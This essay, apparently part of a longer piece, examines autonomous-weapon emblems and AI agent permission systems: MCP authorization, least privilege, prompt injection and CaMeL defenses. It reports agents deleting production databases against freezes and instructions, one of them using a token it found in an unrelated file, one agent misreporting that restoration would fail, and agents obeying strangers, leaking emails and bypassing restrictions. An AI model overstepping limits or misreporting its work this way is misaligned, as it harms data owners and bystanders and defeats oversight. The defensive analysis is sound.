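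That answer assumes that people keep choosing targets as carefully as before. Suppose that commanders' own checks catch 90 percent of mistaken targets and the weapon recognizes half of the rest. Then 5 percent of the mistakes get through. If commanders come to rely on the weapon and their checks catch only 80 percent, 10 percent get through, the same as if the weapon recognized nothing and commanders still caught 90 percent. Any further relaxation would leave civilians worse off than without the weapon's recognition, and those without signs would suffer most. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence had relaxed in this way.

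Critics can also object that an enemy would paint red crosses on its tanks. Abusing the emblem is already illegal, and attackers who respect it have always run this risk, but the risk grows if a weapon automatically refuses to attack anything marked with the emblem, because a trick that works on one weapon will work on every copy. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 attacks are aimed at protected places by mistake, 60 percent of those places display a sign, and the weapon recognizes a sign 90 percent of the time. The weapon will prevent about 2.7 mistaken attacks. If the enemy puts false signs on 1 percent of its 995 lawful targets, the weapon will also refuse about 9 attacks that it should have carried out.

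This could still be a good trade-off. Hitting a hospital can kill dozens of people, while refusing to attack a tank may only delay the attack until a person looks again and overrides the refusal. The trade-off is worse if the tank is about to fire on someone. The proposal therefore suits a weapon that can circle and wait for instructions much better than one with seconds left before impact.

The weapon also has to be able to detect the sign. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) argues that the visible emblem has not kept up with autonomous weapons, and works out a form of it that their most common sensors could recognize. Sharing a hospital's satellite coordinates is no substitute, since attackers have hit hospitals that had shared theirs, in Kunduz and, in 2021, in al-Atareb, Syria. In Gaza, a painted logo did not show up on the drone's camera. A marking of this kind might have,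 but it would have helped only if aid groups could use it and the drone's software could recognize it.

No treaty requires or forbids weapons of this kind. Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, but they left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

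In Kunduz, the proposed check would have had to be in the aircraft's aiming system, because the AC-130 fired shells that could not change course. By MSF's account, the flags on the hospital roof were its own, not the red cross. In Minab, a missile that recognized only treaty signs would still have hit the school, because the Geneva Conventions and their protocols provide no emblem for schools. Designers could also train a missile to recognize playgrounds and soccer pitches, but it would then have to infer civilian use from a building's appearance. It would sometimes be wrong, especially about schools that don't look like schools from the air.

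## How an AI agent's permission system decides, and where it has failed

Scholz and Galliott propose that a weapon check its target for a protected sign. The permission systems around today's AI agents mostly check the agent instead. They check who sent it, what that person allowed it to do, and whether a particular request stays within those limits.

### From a request to a changed record

Suppose Dana, a customer service worker at a furniture shop, asks an AI agent to email a customer about a late sofa and change the delivery date in the shop's database. Many agents reach email, databases and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to outside software. Its current rules, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens on which people let an app read their calendar. Under these rules,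 the change to the database would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's software contacts the database server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope that the software needs. A scope is a label for a set of permitted actions, such as reading records or changing them.
2. The software opens a login page in Dana's browser. Dana approves the scope, and an authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key.
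3. The software repeats its request with the token. The database server checks that the token has not expired and that the authorization server issued it for this database in particular.
4. The server checks whether the token's scope covers the change. If Dana approved only reading, the server refuses again and lists the missing scope, and the software can go back to Dana for it.
5. The shop's own rules settle the rest. They might let customer service staff change delivery dates but not prices. If they allow the change, the database makes it and adds a line to its log.

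If a separate server handles the email, the agent needs a second token, because each server must reject tokens issued for any other. In practice, one user's request may pass through several clients and servers, as Tabata (2026) describes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. Controls can also be much looser, because authorization is optional in MCP and a tool that runs on the user's own computer usually takes its credentials from that computer's settings.

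The log may show only that Dana changed the date, even if the agent did it, because the token identifies Dana. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people commonly give agents their own logins, which makes it hard to tell afterward who did what. MCP does not solve this because its designers deliberately left agent identity out of its scope, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the relevant standards.

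South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose using three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A service that checks all three can confirm that the agent is working for the user within the stated limits.

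In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a video assessment it cannot process, and the agent recommends a diagnosis without the video. If a token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) wrote *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The foundation has proposed that agents act openly on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user. *AI Identity* objects that the foundation's method of asking people for consent cannot keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make.

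NIST's project on agent identity and authorization is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to identify agents, limit their access and keep tamper-proof logs. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it received over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity center has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project would start with agents that organizations run themselves and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, over which organizations have the least control.

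### Checks in the instructions, the tool and the resource

Suppose the shop also wants to prevent the agent from changing customers' bank details. It could write this in the agent's instructions, which are easy to write and can cover things that are hard to define formally, such as not pestering a recently bereaved customer. But a model may misread an instruction or fail to follow it. South and colleagues conclude that limits in ordinary language are too imprecise to rely on alone, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a model translate such limits into formal rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces.

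The shop could instead build the rule into the tool, for example by giving the agent a function that can change only delivery dates. The rule then holds even if the model makes a mistake, as long as the agent has no other access to the database.

A check in the database itself covers every route to the data. But the check uses only the request, so it can verify that the token permits a new delivery date, not that Dana asked for one or that the agent picked the right customer.

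A simple calculation shows how much other routes matter. Let *c* be the share of harmful requests that a check stops when they reach it, and *u* the share that avoid it by taking another route. Then:

share that gets through = *u* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *c*)

If a check in the tool stops 99 percent of the harmful requests it receives, but 10 percent of all harmful requests bypass it, about 11 percent get through. That is slightly more than the 10 percent that would get through with an instruction the agent follows nine times out of ten. A check in the database that covers every route lets through 5 percent if it stops 95 percent of harmful requests.

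Using both the instruction and the tool's check would let through only about 1 percent if their failures were independent. They may not be, because an agent that disregards an instruction in order to finish a task may also be more likely to try another route when a tool blocks it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a system should check every access to every object, a principle they called complete mediation. Complete mediation is harder with AI agents because a single action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research.

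### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for least privilege, giving each program and user only the access the job requires. This limits the damage a mistake can do, though it does not make mistakes rarer. For example, if Dana's agent can change only delivery dates, the worst it can do is enter a wrong date.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows something that should have been blocked, and nobody may notice.

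Suppose an agent needs 40 kinds of action, another 100 kinds would be dangerous, and whoever writes the list forgets 5 percent of the entries. A list of permitted actions would leave out two that the agent needs, and the agent would be unable to continue when it needed them. A list of forbidden actions would leave out five dangerous ones, which would stay available until something went wrong. A permission allowlist therefore fails safely, but a protection allowlist does not, because the agent may treat anyone missing from it as unprotected.

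Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance what an agent will need to do. Booth and colleagues list this as an open question. Under MCP, an agent starts with a narrow scope and gains others as it needs them. But each addition can require the user to approve another request, which adds to approval fatigue.

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. Suppose an agent has to write a report. It could process a few approved records on the company's own computers, or send a much larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, but the task does not need the second plan. They propose that the agent's software first look for an adequate plan π that satisfies:

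*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

*A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and *G* is the set the user has already granted. The software should ask for more only if it finds no plan that stays within *G*. Some choices between plans have no clear answer. For example, one plan might require access to sensitive files while another discloses less-sensitive data to an outsider.

### Limits that a token leaves out

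A system can also record the user's wishes correctly and then fail to enforce them. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records both the content and the recipient, but then issues a token that grants general permission to send mail. The mail server accepts the token as valid and would let the agent send anything to anyone. A stronger token check would not help, because the token never contained the limits on content and recipient.

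They express the requirement as a comparison of two sets:

effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the user approved

Sending the summary to Bob is in the first set but not the second, so the system fails the test even if the agent never sends it. To make such comparisons possible, they suggest "effect contracts", which would state what data a tool can send, who can receive it and what the tool can change. Someone would have to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool's effects can change while its name and inputs stay the same, for example if it starts forwarding data to another company.

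Payment systems have gone further in tying permission to a particular action. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), the user's signed authorization in Google's Agent Payments Protocol contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the transaction details. If those details change, the fingerprint no longer matches. This works well when the user knows exactly what to approve, but it is harder to apply to an open-ended request such as "sort out this week's late deliveries".

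Even a token with exact limits does not show whether the permission has already been used. Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers obey their limits, and the user gets two items. The user can also get two items if a purchase goes through but the confirmation is lost and the agent tries again. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system reserve the item before anyone buys it, in a single step that only one helper can complete. They also recommend giving every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier.

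Canceling a permission can stop an agent's next request, but it can't recall a delivered email, and it may come too late to stop an order that a shop is already processing.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described how a program can misuse its legitimate access on behalf of someone who has none. A company that sold time on a shared computer had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the company's billing records because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

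The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, which was valid. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the company and the user and could not specify which it was using for a particular file.

AI agents are especially prone to this problem because they read both instructions and data as text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a customer's email, an attack called prompt injection. If Dana's agent follows the instruction, steps 3 and 4 of the database check can still succeed.

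MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other servers or passing them on, so a malicious server can't collect a user's token and use it at another server that follows the rules. This doesn't stop an agent from taking instructions from the wrong person.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether agents would obey people other than their owners. Some of these people had no connection to the researchers' laboratory, and the owners had never mentioned them to the agents. They asked the agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests and disclosed 124 email records, but refused a more suspicious-looking request for their own configuration files.

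The failures were mainly of identity and judgment, not scope, since the agents had legitimate access to the email. Apparently nothing outside the model limited commands to the owner, and the agents seem to have judged requests by whether they looked harmful, not by whether the person had the right to make them. The study is a set of cases, not a survey of deployed agents, so it does not show how common such failures are.

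### CaMeL and enforcement outside the model

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to make prompt injection ineffective without relying on a model to recognize it. It divides the work between two language models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not any untrusted text, and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools.
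2. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but cannot call tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can check the data against a security policy, such as a ban on sending private data to people not entitled to read it.

For Dana's request, the program might find the order, extract a new date from the customer's email, update the record and write to the address on file. A hidden instruction in the email could not add another step, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, but it could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong date. A policy might block an impossible date, but not a plausible one that was wrong.

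This protection makes agents less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test that plants attacks in everyday work such as banking and email. The paper attributes many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. It also notes that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect users if an attacker persuades them to paste in a malicious prompt.

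Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. If a program changes a value because of a secret, CaMeL marks the value as secret. But if the secret causes the program to leave the value unchanged, CaMeL does not mark it, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much.

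Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules come with computer-checked proofs. With its checks always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, or about 0.15 percent. If that rate held for independent attempts, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

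CaMeL's guarantees also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent included text it had treated as untrusted data in a message to another. The second agent received the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model processed the attacker's text as instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

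| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The small difference between the last two rows is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and an attack that the researchers designed to exploit the gap between agents succeeded. They ran the agents without data policies, so the results show how well each design keeps attackers from adding or changing steps, not from corrupting the data within them. Multi-CaMeL reduced the agents' usefulness, though only modestly for the strongest models.

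Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds rules about a whole run, which CaMeL has no general way to express. With such a rule, the shop could require the agent to always tell a customer after changing a delivery date.

### Two deleted databases

The two best-documented accidents of 2025 and 2026 did not involve an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, had declared a freeze on changes and told it not to proceed without human approval.

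The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin restored it by hand. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a word that many news stories repeated. A model's account of its own mistake is generated text, not a record of what caused the mistake, and this agent had already been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

Scope failed because an agent doing development work could delete live data. Judgment also failed because the agent ignored the freeze, which seems to have existed only as an instruction. Identity was not at fault, since Lemkin had chosen to use this agent. Afterward Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones, which would protect live data even if an agent ignored another freeze. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

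On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file to send the request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

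Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and had not realized that it could also delete data. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user requested them. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same main facts. The agent's request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other.

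All four kinds of failure contributed:

- **Identity:** Railway's system could not tell the agent from the company's own scripts, because anyone who holds such a token can use it.
- **Scope:** The token gave access to everything in the account.
- **Classification:** The agent apparently took the volume for one that affected only the test system.
- **Judgment:** It chose an irreversible step to solve a minor problem, without asking.

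Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the option wasn't obvious when creating a token. But three of the four kinds that Railway lists differ in which projects they cover, not in what the holder can do there, so a token limited to PocketOS's main project could presumably still have deleted its database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

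CaMeL's approach might have prevented the deletion, because the agent could not have added a step to its original program. But a coding agent often has to choose its next step based on the result of the last one, and a program written in advance leaves little room for that.

NIST warns of this kind of accident in general terms. People leave long-lived tokens in configuration files and logs, and an agent looking for a way to complete its task may find one. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly and cover only a narrow purpose, and methods that prevent anyone but the owner from using a stolen token.

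Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data. It then changed its system so that deletions requested by software take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions made on its website already did. The delay protects data no matter who requested the deletion or why, much as a safe corridor can protect an aircraft with a dead transponder. It suits deletions, which a company can postpone with little harm, better than emails or payments, which people often need at once.

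### The people affected by an action

The deletion also harmed people who had no part in the permission system. Crane wrote that on the Saturday after it, drivers arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. The businesses spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's system checked the token, but it had no information about the drivers who had booked cars through PocketOS's customers. PocketOS knew that rental businesses depended on the database, but it did not run the check. A complete description of the command's effects would have included the lost volume and backups, and perhaps PocketOS, but probably not the drivers.

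Dana's agent could harm someone in the same way without breaking any rules. Suppose it confuses two customers with the same surname and postpones the wrong delivery. The token is genuine, its scope covers delivery dates, and the shop lets Dana change them. The log accurately records what happened. The customer stayed home from work to wait for a sofa, but the system represents them only as a record the agent had permission to edit.

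This gap exists because access control is meant to let the owners of data and equipment decide who may use them. Owners often protect other people too, because their interests coincide. PocketOS wanted to keep its bookings as much as the drivers did. But a debt collector may lose little when its agent sends a threatening letter to the wrong address, and the agent's permission to send letters would still be valid.

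Some newer designs do account for other people. CaMeL's policies can depend on who is entitled to read a message, and Zhou and Zhang's effect contracts would list who receives data. Both address disclosure of information more than other kinds of harm. Booth and colleagues' questions about authorization cover how agents prove their authority, how users delegate it and how to keep it narrow, but not how to identify outsiders an authorized action might hurt.

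The shop could add such a rule itself, either by requiring the order number as well as the surname before any change to a delivery, or by holding changes to medical bed orders until a person has called the customer. Ordinary software could enforce either rule as reliably as it enforces a scope. But to write the second rule, the shop would have to know which customers depended on a delivery for their health, and its database might record only that they had ordered a bed.

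## Can a credential list protect people from an AI agent? The argument premise by premise

The furniture shop could try to close this gap with a protection allowlist of customers who depend on a delivery for their health. A bank, a city or an AI company could likewise list everyone its agents must not harm. The strongest case for such a list has six premises:

1. Every protected party has a credential.
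2. The agent's software can read the credential when it needs to.
3. Nobody can misuse the credential.
4. The software checks the list before every harmful action.
5. The software knows whom each action affects.
6. If an affected party matches no entry, the agent treats that party with restraint.

If the first five premises hold, the software always detects in time that an action would harm a protected party, so it can block the action. Restraint toward unmatched parties is a backup in case one of the other premises fails.

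All six premises can be nearly true in a closed setting. For example, a payroll agent might be able to change only the records of a company's 200 employees. Everyone it can directly affect has an employee number, the database links each record to one person, and a check in the database covers every change. The argument weakens as an agent can affect more people who have no connection with the organization that runs it.

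### Who would have a credential

One existing proposal could give most people a credential. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler and colleagues, describes a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a tax office, first checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. The holder can then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a valid credential, without showing the credential itself. The website learns that the visitor is a person, but not their name. If the visitor agrees, it also learns that they have not used the credential there before.

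The proposal is meant to stop one person from posing as thousands online, not to protect people from AI agents. But it shows how hard it would be to cover everyone. About 850 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, have no official identity document, so a credential based on government records would leave them out at first. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. The paper recommends having several issuers, and fallback procedures for people whose citizenship or residence changes. It also suggests that the credentials could eventually reach some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.

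Even if everyone enrolled, a credential list would not settle what counts as harming someone. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by emailing him a letter of thanks. The agent belonged to AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, whose goal for the day was "Do random acts of kindness." Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, traced how the agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. A personhood credential would not have helped, because the agent had already identified Pike as a person and emailed him for that reason.

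### Reading a credential, and misusing one

Software has advantages over radio for reading credentials. Terrain can't block a database lookup, and a program can retry a failed lookup within milliseconds. Engineers can also add a few test entries to the list and look them up every minute, so they soon notice if the list hasn't loaded.

But people can present a credential only to a system that asks for it, and the people an agent affects are often absent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger takes no part in the exchange, so the software would have to match the name on the booking to an entry on the list, and the two may use different identifiers. South and colleagues distinguish local identifiers for AI agents, which work only within one organization's systems, from global ones that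 work across the internet. People's identifiers can also be local, since an airline may identify someone by a booking number and a hospital may use a patient number.

A global identifier for every person would solve this, but any credential that makes people easier to match across systems also makes them easier to track, because companies can combine their records. Personhood credentials prevent such tracking by giving the holder a different pseudonym at each website. Even if the websites and the issuer work together, they cannot use the credential to connect the pseudonyms. For the same reason, the airline's agent could not use the credential to discover that its passenger is a patient on the hospital's list.

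Digital signatures make credentials hard to forge, but people can still lend or sell genuine ones. *Personhood credentials* warns of "authentication farms", where people would use their own credentials to get bots past the checks. It recommends expiry dates or regular re-authentication, and a limit of one credential per person from each issuer. With five issuers, one person could hold five credentials, enough for some privacy but far too few to pose as a crowd.

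Fraudsters would also want a credential that stops agents from acting against its holder, because it could keep a bank's agent from freezing their accounts. If the bank then stopped trusting these credentials, honest holders would lose their protection. The bank could instead let a credential pause the freeze until an employee has reviewed the case, though a fraudster might use the delay to move the money.

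Revoking the credentials of people who abuse them is not a good answer either. Under the personhood proposal, a website can suspend someone who breaks its rules and refuse them new accounts. That is reasonable when the credential gives access to a service, but an agent must still not harm someone who has broken a website's rules.

### Actions that avoid the check

A tool or database can refuse every request that has not passed the check, whatever the AI agent has concluded, while a combat crew has to remember to make the check and interpret the result under pressure. This is perhaps the best reason to expect a protection list to work better for AI agents than IFF has worked for aircraft.

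A credential list protects people from an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach them. After the complaints about the email to Pike, the AI Village team instructed its agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison first thought that disabling their email accounts would be better, but then realized that agents with unrestricted access to a computer could open a browser and register for new ones. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found an unexpected route by using a stranger's website as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* concludes that even nominally read-only access is not a complete security boundary.

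The check also has to recognize which actions are harmful. One polite email does little harm, but if 1,000 agents each send one to the same person, every message can pass the check and the recipient's inbox still becomes unusable. To catch this, all the agents' traffic would have to go through a shared gateway that counts messages per recipient. One company could build such a gateway for its own agents, but it could not count messages from anyone else's.

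Finally, the check has to come before the agent acts. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a confirmation screen shown after the agent has made a payment or sent a message records consent too late. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents and found that only six clearly showed where in the process someone could intervene. Other systems may have such controls that are not publicly documented.

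### Effects that nobody recorded

Software can often identify whom an action affects. An email has recipients, a payment has a payee, and a customer record usually belongs to one customer. A list that covered only these direct effects could still prevent many harms.

Indirect effects are much harder to trace. When a manufacturer's agent orders supplies, the order changes the vendor's order book and a rival vendor's revenue. If the supplies matter for safety, the order also changes the risk to the manufacturer's workers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this example to show that an agent's actions can affect people who had no part in authorizing it, which economists call an externality. The order might contain only a product code, a quantity and a price.

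Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an assistant can harm a bystander in this way without intending to. They built simulated worlds on a grid, with a user, a bystander, and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach goals, and boxes could block their way. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next:

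empowerment = *I*(the person's next *H* actions; the state of the world after *H* steps)

*I* is mutual information, how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. For example, if a person chooses at random among four moves that lead to four different outcomes, their empowerment over that step is 2 bits. If boxes block the person so that all four moves lead to the same outcome, their empowerment is 0.

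The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over a run is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The researchers also proved that this must happen if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense so often that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains from the assistant's other actions.

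These percentages do not predict how often real assistants will harm bystanders. The simulated people followed fixed behaviors and could not adapt or complain, and under the definition any net loss of empowerment counts, however small. But the harm came about in a realistic way. Yang and colleagues compare it to an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for others to coordinate their work.

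A protection list would not have helped the bystander, because the assistant was moving a box and the list would have had no entry for the box. Likewise, a room reservation does not name the colleagues who wanted the room. Changing the assistant's objective might work better. In the same worlds, the rate of disempowerment varied greatly with the objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Designers could reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. The assistant would then need to know that there is a bystander, but not who the bystander is.

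### An example with 100,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions that each affect one protected party. Of these parties, 98 percent have registered. The software can read 99.5 percent of the registered parties' credentials. It links 99 percent of the effects to the right party, and in the other cases it does not notice that anyone is affected. These figures are all invented. If the check always runs, nobody misuses a credential, and the failures are independent, the list works for:

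100,000 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 96,530 actions

The other 3,470 or so cases go unprotected, though some may cause no damage. In 1,000 of them, the software doesn't detect the affected party. In about 1,980 it detects the party but finds no registration, and in about 485 it fails to read a valid credential.

If the agent leaves unmatched parties alone, it protects the people in the last two groups. About 1,000 unprotected actions remain, because the system never detected that they affected anyone. The table shows what happens if one of the figures changes.

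| Change | Unprotected actions with the list alone | Unprotected actions if unmatched parties are left alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,470 | 1,000 |
| Only 90% of parties have registered | 11,350 | 1,000 |
| Every party has registered | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Every credential is readable | 2,980 | 1,000 |
| The software links 99.9% of effects | 2,590 | 100 |

The 90 percent row roughly represents a credential that requires an official identity document, if the agent's actions affected people all over the world. If the agent relies on the list alone, registering everyone helps more than perfecting the reader or cutting linking errors to a tenth. Once the agent leaves unmatched parties alone, registering more people prevents no further harm, and only better knowledge of its actions' effects does. The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. If 5 percent of its actions skipped the check, about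 5,950 people would go unprotected even if it otherwise left unmatched parties alone.

Assuming that the failures are independent makes little difference to the total, but it matters a great deal for who gets harmed. With the list alone, between about 2,490 and 3,490 actions go unprotected, however the failures overlap. If the actions affect 10,000 people ten times each and the linking errors are random, the software misses about 960 people at least once, nearly all of them only once. If all the errors come from 100 people's faulty records, it misses those 100 people every time.

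### When everyone unknown is protected

In this example, people are protected mostly because the agent holds back from acting against anyone it can't match to the list. But an agent that spares both the people on the list and the people not on it spares everyone, so the list makes no difference to what it does. An agent that sends bills, cancels bookings or closes accounts has to be able to act on someone, and something other than the list, such as a contract or a person's approval, must show that it may. This moves the burden of proof from the person who might be harmed to whoever wants to act.

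The list can still be useful if restraint means something less strict than leaving people alone. For example, the agent might never close a listed customer's account, but might close an unlisted one after a warning and a week's wait.

Strict restraint can also require a lot of review. If the 100,000 actions are part of a million, and the agent may legitimately take the other 900,000, a person or system has to approve those. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 7,500 hours, and would probably stop reading the requests long before the end.

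Online services have tried partly reversing the burden of proof with age checks. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. If the result is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers, which reduces exposure to content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults given this version by mistake can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside company.

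Discord, a chat service, takes a similar approach. In February 2026, Discord (2026) announced that protections for teenagers would be the global default, then delayed the change after users objected. The version launched in September estimates a user's age from signals such as the account's age and the groups it has joined, but not from messages. If there are too few signals to place an account in an age group, Discord applies additional protections in the meantime. Both companies add protections when they are unsure of a user's age, but neither treats every user as a child.

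Both companies acknowledge that the estimates are sometimes wrong. OpenAI warned in *Building towards age prediction* that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle, and Discord says a small percentage of accounts will end up in the wrong group. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated prediction can also move an account to the teenage version after its owner has been using the adult one.

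Another set of invented figures shows how such errors add up. A service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors. Its model confidently recognizes 95 percent of the adults but mistakes 5 percent of the minors for adults. The service treats everyone else as a minor.

| | Treated as adults | Treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 |
| Minors | 5,000 | 95,000 |

Nearly a third of the people in the restricted version are adults, and 5,000 minors still get the unrestricted one. The restricted default doesn't protect these minors because the model confidently classified them as adults. The service will also get far more complaints about restricted adults than about unrestricted minors, since minors with full access have little reason to complain. The imaginary service would not ask 86 percent of its users to confirm their age, including the 5,000 minors it had wrongly cleared.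 Discord's statement that more than 90 percent of its users will not be asked is therefore little evidence of accuracy.

Adults misjudged as minors may have to give up some privacy to correct the mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that Persona may ask for an official ID or a selfie video, and that some adults resented having to share more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* raised a similar objection to the February plan, under which adults whose age group Discord could not determine would have had to scan their face or upload an ID. Discord has since added methods that require neither, such as a credit card. It says outside companies handle the evidence and send back only an age signal.

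Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification an ineffective method borrowed from social media and instead prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These can work alongside an age default, and ChatGPT already offers parental controls as well.

Despite these drawbacks, the reversed burden has one great advantage over a protection list, which is that a child does not have to register, carry a credential or even know that the rule exists. The only people who may have to prove anything are adults who want the less restricted version. The rule works because every user has an account to which the service can apply the default, but the passenger whose trip is cancelled by someone else's agent has no account with that agent.

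### How the comparison with combat changes

Developers can test a software check much more often than an army can test a missile. To be 95 percent confident that a check misses fewer than one protected party in 1,000, they need to run about 3,000 test cases without a miss, which a program can do overnight. But an agent with many users might act a million times a week, and a miss rate of one in 1,000 would mean up to 1,000 misses. The test cases also include only people the developers thought of, so they are least useful for finding effects that nobody expected.

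Agents also usually have more time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had about a minute to decide and believed their lives were at stake. An agent that is unsure whether an email will upset someone can wait until Monday to send it. But if an agent's job is to block fraudulent payments or disconnect hacked computers, waiting could do serious harm, as it would for a crew facing a real missile.

The numbers are an even stronger reason for restraint here than they were over Iraq, where friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles that a missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. Most people an ordinary business agent deals with are not enemies of anyone, and nearly all of them will lack a special credential, so its absence is no evidence that harming them is acceptable.

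Software can make some mistakes reversible. A company can delay a deletion or a payment, while a missile crew has only seconds to stop a mistaken launch. But a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and the person affected may not know about the action at all.

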